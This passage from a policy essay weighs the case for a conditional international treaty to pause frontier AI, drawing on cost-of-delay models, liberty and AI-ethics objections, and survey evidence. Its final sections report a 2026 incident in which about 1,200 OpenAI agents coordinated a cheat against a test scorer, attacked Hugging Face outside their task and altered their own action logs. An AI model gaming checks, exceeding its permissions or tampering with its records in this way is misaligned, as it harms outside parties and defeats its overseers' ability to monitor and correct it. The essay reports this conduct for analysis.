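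that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same calculation would put the limit at one third. The model also compares launching now with never launching at all, and few treaty advocates want the second.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, by his formula it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year before they could benefit. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately is best even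 at 50%, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait. In most of the settings he tries, the best delay is under ten years.

In a more detailed version of his model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system of human-level ability, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds imperfect safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. The case for a treaty trigger uses much the same reasoning. But the model also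 suggests that a treaty could pause development too early, since in his model a pause is worth most when researchers have a nearly finished system to work on.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note introducing the forum version, he adds that choosing the best timeline overall would require weighing important factors he left out. The largest is future generations, because the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. An earlier model of the same choice, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that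 a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while people who valued only their own survival should accept a higher risk. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper points out that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia, which is accurate for governments but doesn't show that they are right.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simpler calculation shows what the argument means for a treaty. Suppose a delay lasts *T* years and costs *d* a year in benefits forgone. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and Δ*p* the amount by which the delay reduces its probability. The delay is worthwhile if Δ*p* × *L* > *d* × *T*, or

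Δ*p* > *dT*/*L*.

For example, if *T* = 5 and *d* = 1, the delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points when *L* = 1,000, and by more than 5 percentage points when *L* = 100.

Bostrom's daily death toll, which comes to about 62 million deaths a year, gives a rough idea of which ratio to use. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, the deaths of eight billion people would equal about 130 years of delay, which is close to the second case. If it would prevent only a tenth, the figure is about 1,300 years, close to the first. Counting future generations would raise the figure much further. So people who agree about the danger can still differ tenfold on how much a pause must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, depending on how much good they expect AI to do. This is a problem for Pethokoukis, because if he is right that real-world constraints rule out explosive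 growth, a year's delay sacrifices less than Plan A's designers assume, which weakens the case against waiting.

For a conditional treaty, the pause may never happen. The earlier formula put all of a treaty's costs into a single figure, *c*, but here it helps to separate them. Let *w* be the probability that the trigger is met, and *s* the total cost of the standing duties, such as audits. The treaty is worthwhile if

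*w* × (Δ*p* × *L* − *d* × *T*) > *s*.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *w* is 10%, *L* is 1,000, and a five-year pause after the trigger would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The pause would prevent an expected loss of 20 but cause a loss of 5, for a net gain of 15. Since the pause has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected gain is 1.5. Audits that cost 0.1 a year would cancel out that gain in fifteen years.

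An immediate five-year pause does worse on the same numbers. It loses 5 for certain, and its expected benefit is 2 if the danger exists only in the cases where the trigger would be met. The cost-of-delay argument can therefore rule out an immediate ban without ruling out a conditional treaty. But if *L* is only 100, the pause gains 2 and loses 5 even after the trigger is met, and cheap audits can't make it worthwhile. False alarms also weaken the case for the treaty. If half of all triggers were false, the pause would have to cut the risk by 4 points after a true trigger to average 2 points across all triggers. The formula also leaves out any good the audits do by themselves, which would favor the treaty.

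### Whether a pause would cost that much

Treaty advocates answer that a pause in frontier training would leave most useful AI alone. In response to Andreessen's essay, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The later proposals from MIRI's researchers, the Existential Risk Observatory and the group that wants a ten-year pause would all let people keep using existing models. A compute threshold also exempts many specialized models, which need much less compute than frontier models. If hospitals and companies adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they could spend a pause learning to use what they already have.

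This lowers *d*, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. In Bostrom's calculations, the great gains come from superintelligence itself, which a pause postpones. He doubts that systems just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials. Nobody can list the discoveries an untrained model would have made, so this loss is easy to overlook. The argument is still current. After Amodei's essay appeared in September 2026, the podcast ChinaTalk discussed how an eighteen-month pause would affect the search for cancer cures. Bostrom makes one large exception. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, he thinks waiting as long as fifty years for safer AI might make sense.

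Advocates can also limit how long a pause lasts. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become permanent, because at every deadline the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. If a five-year pause has a one-in-five chance of lasting fifty years, its average length is 14 years, and in the illustration with *L* = 1,000 the required reduction in risk rises from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. A treaty could end each pause automatically unless its members voted to renew it. Bostrom mentions that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

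A pause with a deadline might expire before anyone had solved the problem that prompted it. Bostrom also warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might leap ahead as soon as the pause ended, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. A pause followed by such a leap would have a small or even negative Δ*p*.

### The fear of a global regulator

Thierer's other argument would apply even if delaying AI did no harm. He mainly criticizes a 2019 proposal in which Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilization. To stop such work everywhere, Thierer argues, an authority would have to know what every scientist was doing. It couldn't watch only the dangerous projects, because harmful and useful systems depend on largely the same science. Researchers who feared losing trade secrets or displeasing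 an official would abandon useful work. He also warns that governments could turn the same surveillance on people's communications and movements. Thierer quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok: "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." On the Technology Liberation Front blog (2023), Thierer describes this as trading a hypothetical danger from AI for a very real one from authoritarian control over computing and science.

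A worldwide rule is also harder to correct than a national one. When one country bans a technology by mistake, its citizens can see how other countries fare without the ban. Bostrom notes that a tightly enforced global prohibition would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, and so might become permanent.

Thierer cites a 1951 prediction by the philosopher Bertrand Russell as a historical precedent. Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. None of them happened. His mistake shows that a brilliant person can be wrong about the need for world government, but not how close the world came to catastrophe. Governments also negotiated limits on nuclear weapons in the meantime.

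Thierer's warning of global tyranny is hard to reconcile with his claim that no surveillance system could cover every place where people might do risky research. An authority that missed much of the world would not be a global tyranny, though it could still oppress the people it reached. He also argued in 2023 that people can do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware. That is true of much research but not of training frontier models, which inspectors could police without watching scientists.

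The objection therefore applies more to some conditional treaties than to others, depending on their design. The Observatory's version relies on a network of national institutes to test models and on states to enforce a pause. MIRI's draft covers even quite small clusters of chips, so it comes closer to what Thierer fears. If a conditional treaty's limits had to keep tightening, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests, the danger he describes would grow.

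### Limiting the treaty body

Drafters can restrict what a treaty body does. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cautions the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to need several institutions with different members, most of them adapted from existing ones. A treaty could let one body test models and leave enforcement to others. It could also forbid the agency to build its own AI, which matters a great deal because the joint international laboratory that some proposals allow would have sole control of the most powerful systems. However, several bodies that must agree will act more slowly than one, and a conditional treaty has to take effect quickly once a warning comes.

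Hammond and Zvi reply to the liberty objection more directly, arguing that doing nothing could concentrate power even more. Hammond expects companies to automate AI research soon and lists runaway concentration of power among the ways an uncoordinated intelligence explosion could ruin liberal societies. He adds that liberalism began when people gave some power to a common authority to stop killing each other. Zvi asks why anyone would expect a liberal order to survive if one lab were far ahead of the others and its AI systems outperformed people at everything.

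Bostrom's comparison of pauses gives accelerationists some support. He thinks a national moratorium with an exemption for security work could push AI into the military and make a coup easier. An international agreement covering all new frontier systems, with effective inspection, might avoid that, in his view. The Observatory's treaty would cover armies as well as companies.

These replies persuade only people who expect one developer to pull far ahead. Those who expect gradual progress foresee many competing companies, none able to dominate the others, and think the treaty body is more likely to become a monopoly. This explains why Hammond and Thierer, who both defend liberty and markets, reach such different conclusions about coordination.

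Thierer accepts some precautionary restrictions, which he thinks are easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. A conditional treaty comes closer to meeting this test than a ban does, because it requires evidence before a pause. He would still doubt that it could work, because he expects no major power to restrict itself while its adversaries advance. He also criticizes the record of nonproliferation treaties, as does Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

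## Objections from AI ethics scholars

Thierer fears that governments will regulate AI too heavily, but AI ethics scholars mostly want more binding regulation than companies face now. These scholars study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they object to organising regulation around a superintelligence that does not exist. They have mostly been responding to open letters and talk of extinction, so their views on a conditional treaty have to be inferred.

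### The reply to the 2023 pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its citations included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded three days later in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the paper.

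They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that people should give great moral weight to the distant future. Instead, they proposed binding rules that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products produce.

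A conditional treaty would be an agreement between states rather than a letter to laboratories, but it would share the feature of the letter that bothered these scholars most. The Existential Risk Observatory's promise to leave existing AI alone might reassure accelerationists, but the scholars' statement locates the harm in existing AI. Such a treaty could work exactly as intended and do nothing for a gig worker, or for someone police arrest because of a faulty face match.

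### Present harms and political attention

Tim Scott, writing for the news site Truthout, made a similar complaint about "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 letter from AI company employees. He accepts that coordinated restraint may be necessary and thinks a real slowdown could slow job losses and reduce demand for psychologically harmful data work. But the letter does not mention these harms in its case for restraint, and Scott thinks debate over a hypothetical loss of control can draw attention away from them.

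Scott cites a Brennan Center report which found that Black people account for at least eight in ten known wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition. He also points out that American immigration officers use facial recognition, and that the Pentagon's Maven programme uses machine learning to pick out potential targets from imagery. On workplace surveillance, exploited and displaced workers, and AI's demand for energy and water, he cites the 2025 Landscape Report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power.

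Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, raised a moral objection in an earlier interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people don't matter until then. She was talking about existential risk in general, but a treaty whose only trigger is loss of control would also delay action until the most privileged are in danger.

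Advocates reply that governments can regulate both kinds of harm. The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that claims of distraction are usually false, because concern about one danger of AI tends to go with concern about others. A treaty might also compete less for attention than a domestic bill, since the diplomats who negotiated it would not otherwise be investigating biased hiring software. But legislators' time and the supply of officials who understand AI models are both limited. In the earlier formula, the cost *c* would include any present harm that a government neglected because of the treaty.

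A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders suggests how one concern can take precedence over another even among people who hold both. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was signed by AI safety organisations alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They ask for mandatory safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI, which they call the minimum, and list further protections for children who use chatbots among the measures that also "deserve Congress's attention". Someone had to choose which measures counted as the minimum, though one letter can't establish a pattern, and the groups also ask Congress to leave states free to pass stronger laws.

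### What the survey experiments found

The best evidence on distraction concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

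Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the first study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction argument predicts a decrease. In the third study, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, but the second was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

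In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The corrected *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. So the experiments give little reason to think that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs.

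But Hoes and Gilardi tested five headlines, and by September 2026 warnings of extinction had been leading the news for weeks. Their participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislature has to choose which bill to debate. The first two studies did include ranking questions, which would force such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's article uses the separate ratings to test for distraction. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that their finding weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes claimed no more than that when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Testing whether warnings distract policymakers would require comparing hearings, bills and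 enforcement budgets before and after a surge of warnings.

Treaty advocates may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, while concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction had by then drawn little public attention away from other issues, and treaty supporters would do better to campaign with the ethics scholars than against them. However, their preprint predates the alarms of 2026, which had much more effect on politicians.

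### Whether warnings are publicity

Gebru thinks the warnings serve the people who make them. In Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast interview, she describes a coded message that the "machine god" will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects this message to the defence contracts AI companies want and to the planned share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), an interview from two days after President Trump and AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards, she says that companies market unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. In both interviews she is talking about company lobbying, not treaties.

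The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a related point using the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until it disappears. It argues that the more the public discusses what AI might decide to do, the less it discusses what AI's makers are doing. The phrase "loss of control" encourages this, because it makes the AI system the actor. However, a treaty's legal duties would fall on governments and developers, and if an audit found that a company had ignored known safeguards, it would be quite clear who was to blame.

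Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the publicity theory is plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that such warnings would make a very stupid corporate plot, and that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

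These are good reasons to think the fear is sincere, but a sincere warning could still work as advertising by impressing investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation than advertising, that the success of ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it. Gebru's version is hard to test because it fits whether or not the companies hold share offerings. She says that they were stepping up the rhetoric with offerings in mind, and that they now use it as an excuse not to hold them.

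A company that agreed to a binding treaty to advertise the power of its models could lose its next model. Endorsing a conditional treaty is less risky, because the company can tell the world now that it is building something fearsome and gives up training only if the trigger is met. Its attitude to the audits, which begin at once, would therefore be better evidence of its sincerity than its support for an eventual pause. Distrust of the companies can also lead to stricter rules. In 2026, dozens of technology firms asked for government help against AI-driven cyberattacks. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen answered that a threat serious enough for urgent government action also warrants binding rules and independent oversight, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

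Ethics scholars also complain that people who warn about AI risk accept the companies' account of where the technology is going. KQED's podcast on AI hype discusses *The AI Con*, the 2025 book in which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise both AI's "boosters" and its "doomers". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the two groups are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. The 2023 statement had already denied that the race to build larger models was a fixed path on which people could choose only their speed. A conditional treaty is open to this criticism because it sets out when development must stop but says little about what companies should build or for whom. This omission makes the treaty incomplete, but it is not a reason to expect the treaty to cause harm.

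### Who writes the terms

The 2023 statement agreed with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but it also opposed leaving them to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. It said the people who should have a say include migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers.

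None of these people has an obvious place in the proposed treaties. In *AI 2040*, two governments make the deal, and in the Observatory's version, technical institutes judge each model. The Observatory based its suggested risk limit on the risk it said society accepts from nuclear reactors, but it did not say who would speak for society about AI. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports Gebru's worry that treating AI mainly as a security matter can remove decisions from public debate. An arms-control negotiation would be an extreme case because much of it would be secret.

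The objection also concerns inequality between countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 paper, questions why wealthy parties in the global North should decide that extinction is the most important risk. It doesn't dismiss that risk, and argues that the usual focus on immediate harms also misses much of what matters in the global South. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, who has her own company, told NDTV in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that talk of slowing down is largely about "who gets to dictate who slows down". She expects it to lead to unequal access.

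Scott expects safety regulators to depend on the same low-paid, hidden workforce that companies now use to test models and review their outputs. A treaty's audits would probably need such workers too, though drafters could easily overlook them. Writing labour standards into the audit rules would take little effort, and it would be one of the few ways a treaty aimed at future harm could also reduce harm happening now.

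In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would probably not be able to meet in time to judge an alarming test result, but it could debate beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what should count as a trigger. This is one advantage of writing the terms early, because in an emergency only the people already involved in the decision would have any influence. States would still have to agree to follow the assembly's advice, and the most powerful ones have little reason to.

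### The 2026 coalition and its critics

By 2026 some of the old opponents were signing the same documents. The Future of Life Institute, whose letter had provoked the 2023 statement, invited about 90 people to New Orleans that January and excluded the industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions and faith groups endorsed alongside ControlAI and Pause AI, two groups that campaign against superintelligence. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that the declaration's 34 principles cover concentrated power, human control and corporate accountability, among other topics. Whittaker, Yoshua Bengio and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon all endorsed it.

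The declaration covers both kinds of harm. It calls for labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives. According to The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it also calls for a halt to the race for superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. This reverses the order of a conditional treaty and brings the coalition closer to Miotti's cap, which states could lift only on evidence of safety. Whittaker's endorsement doesn't show that she has changed her mind about existential risk, since someone who cares only about surveillance and corporate power could find plenty in the declaration to support.

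Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, reached a similar position that September in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said people can't trust anything the industry's billionaires say but should believe that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents more.

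Gebru and Bender have not joined this reconciliation. Prospect reports that Bender laments how news coverage in 2026 has treated industry insiders as the experts. Hooker does not think extinction is a credible risk, and she believes a slowdown would be largely cosmetic because capable models are already in use. Politicians on the American left have meanwhile moved towards the treaty advocates. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for action. In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru complains that the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that politicians who rely on press releases instead of asking independent mathematicians draft laws badly.

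## Whether the evidence of catastrophic risk justifies a treaty

Gebru objects to politicians who take their evidence from AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that even honest estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too poorly founded to justify restricting what people build. They say nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero, and they want governments to treat finding out as a goal in its own right.

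### What makes a risk speculative

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further observation or research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it is above zero. If an analyst puts it at 10% over the next decade, the number mostly reflects how events might unfold, and further observation is unlikely to settle the question in advance.

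They put catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, in the same class as the asteroid. Whether it can happen depends on assumptions about how AI systems behave and how organisations deploy them, and research can test those assumptions. They consider it by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, so the objection applies most strongly to a treaty triggered by loss of control.

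The comparison with the asteroid YR4 supports the objection less than it seems to, because astronomers knew when YR4 would arrive and could keep measuring it for years, so there was almost no harm in waiting for a better estimate. No one knows the corresponding date for AI, and developers replace the models being studied every few months. Proof that this year's models cannot escape control would be weak evidence about next year's. A speculative risk can also be large. If an asteroid big enough to end civilisation had a 2% chance of impact, few governments would wait for the last measurement before working on a way to deflect it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that one can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority.

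Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then 2%. Research that ruled the danger out would lower that figure to zero, and research that confirmed it would raise it to 10%. Research that could change the estimate this much is well worth paying for if it finishes in time, but the calculation doesn't show that a 2% risk is too low to act on.

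### Probabilities without a reference class or a model

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a reference class of millions of earlier accidents. A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from a precise model, which consists of the rules of the game and the contents of the deck. AI catastrophe has neither a reference class nor a precise model, so each estimate is a forecaster's personal judgement, and the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor first made this case in a July 2024 essay about how speculation gets "laundered through pseudo-quantification", as they describe it in *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays.

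This directly challenges the formula from the first section, in which signing early is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. Suppose the loss *L* is 1,000, the treaty costs 1, and *q*, its chance of averting the danger, is one in ten. The treaty then breaks even when *p* is 1%. Its expected benefit is ten times its cost if *p* is 10%, but only a tenth of its cost if *p* is 0.1%. When serious people give both estimates and neither side can show the other to be wrong, they can't use the formula to settle whether to sign early. Estimates of *q* are no better grounded than estimates of *p*.

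But a risk can lack a reference class without being speculative, as the nuclear case shows. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, against a country that had none, so the analyst's 10% is also a personal judgement. Governments were still able to sign arms-control treaties without agreeing on the probability of war, because everyone accepted that the danger was real. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends much more on doubt about whether the AI danger exists than on the poor quality of the numbers.

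Other researchers have tried to make judgments about the risk more rigorous. Carpenter and colleagues (2025) propose that some people write detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, others independently attach numbers to those accounts, as an insurance underwriter would, and decision-makers then combine the results. They say this would temper both complacency and overreaction but could not remove the deep uncertainty. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a method for checking whether a decision-maker understands a safety argument well enough to act on it. One of their two trial cases was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They found that such an argument can still be tied to evidence, but that where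 uncertainty is extreme the connection may depend on theory instead of measurements on a system. The advocates' evidence fits this description, since much of it bears on the danger only if one first accepts some theory.

Some people would decide without probabilities. In a September 2026 column in the New Indian Express, the public policy specialist Aditya Sinha recalls the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that when the stakes are irreversible, the bad forecast should take precedence. Sinha also points out that the rule has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. A large enough loss justifies any pause, and the people who want the pause are the ones who say how large the loss is.

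### Restrictions that reasonable people can reject

Even a well-founded estimate might not be enough for Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, the state can easily justify funding research on AI risk but would struggle to justify requiring a licence to train a model. They say many scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill thought the government was overstepping its legitimate authority, because its reasons would do little to persuade anyone who did not already share the bill's premises.

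The principle is attractive, but it considers only the freedom of the companies building AI. People who live near a chemical plant can ask for an inspection without proving that it will explode, and a person who thinks superintelligence might kill her could reasonably reject a company's decision to build it. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out nearly every early rule about a new technology, since reasonable people nearly always disagree at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far, as they support compulsory reporting and transparency. The principle is best read as requiring wider agreement for more restrictive measures, so that a pause in training needs much wider agreement than an audit.

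### What the experts and officials say

Some people who warn of catastrophe have estimated its probability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees of AI companies tend to be more worried than junior ones. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to another Common Dreams article. Sinha's column mentions that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled an AI race using a 15% probability of catastrophe, the median answer to a survey. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

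These figures are less consistent than they look. Hubinger gives a chance of extinction within ten years, Hinton's reported estimate has no time limit, and the 2024 survey's figure covers a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. If the median is 10%, many respondents may still have answered close to zero. The researchers know more than the public about how models work, but they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

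Still, the surveys show that more than a fringe takes the danger seriously. This should matter under Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle, because it is difficult to call a belief unreasonable when so many people in the field hold it. But the surveys don't show that the opposite belief is unreasonable.

Officials have warned of catastrophic risk but have not offered a probability that could settle the dispute. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in September 2026 that the AI race was a step change towards greater existential risks, Common Dreams reported. A scientific panel that the General Assembly set up under its 2024 Global Digital Compact has the more useful task of reporting what is known about AI and what is not. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues noted. This limitation weakens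 the arguments of both sides, since a test that can't prove safety may also miss the danger that a treaty's trigger depends on.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Until 2026, most of the evidence of catastrophic risk came from theory and laboratory demonstrations. The attack on Hugging Face was a real event with an outside victim. The fullest account of it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July.

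OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with such a task. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task by joining experiments meant to produce information for the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours they had a cheat that would work throughout the test.

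The agents then spent days trying to get the cheat past the test's automated scorer. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, even though they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Most of this effort was unnecessary because, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

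METR disclosed the limits of its inquiry. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigators also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain but give no reason to doubt that the attack happened or that the agents coordinated it.

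OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Kapoor and Narayanan list other cases, in which agents from OpenAI communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and agents attacked a software repository before the Hugging Face break-in and tried to upload malicious software. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to get information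 or access). The think tank places this and two other incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control.

### What the incidents can and cannot prove

The incidents establish that real AI systems can act together, without authorisation, against people who have nothing to do with their task. *Agency and Agents*, a post by the management scholar Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, says they show that the control risks of AI are "not hypothetical". In the terms used above, *h* is now 100% for small-scale loss of control.

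For catastrophe, *h* is still in dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents at OpenAI never copied their own parameters to outside computers. They kept running on OpenAI's machines, where the company could presumably have switched them off. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why, so the incident didn't test whether agents would resist being stopped. It also isn't a sound basis for estimating a probability. The agents that took part were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, but they were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and the rate at which such agents misbehave is weak evidence of how often others would.

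Detection was the weakest safeguard in July. The agents worked for days before anyone noticed, and Hugging Face raised the alarm. It contained the damage, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists new credentials and faster alerts among its responses. But a treaty that depends on warnings needs someone to notice them, and in this case the developer did not, although it had every reason and means to look.

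### How each camp reads the incidents

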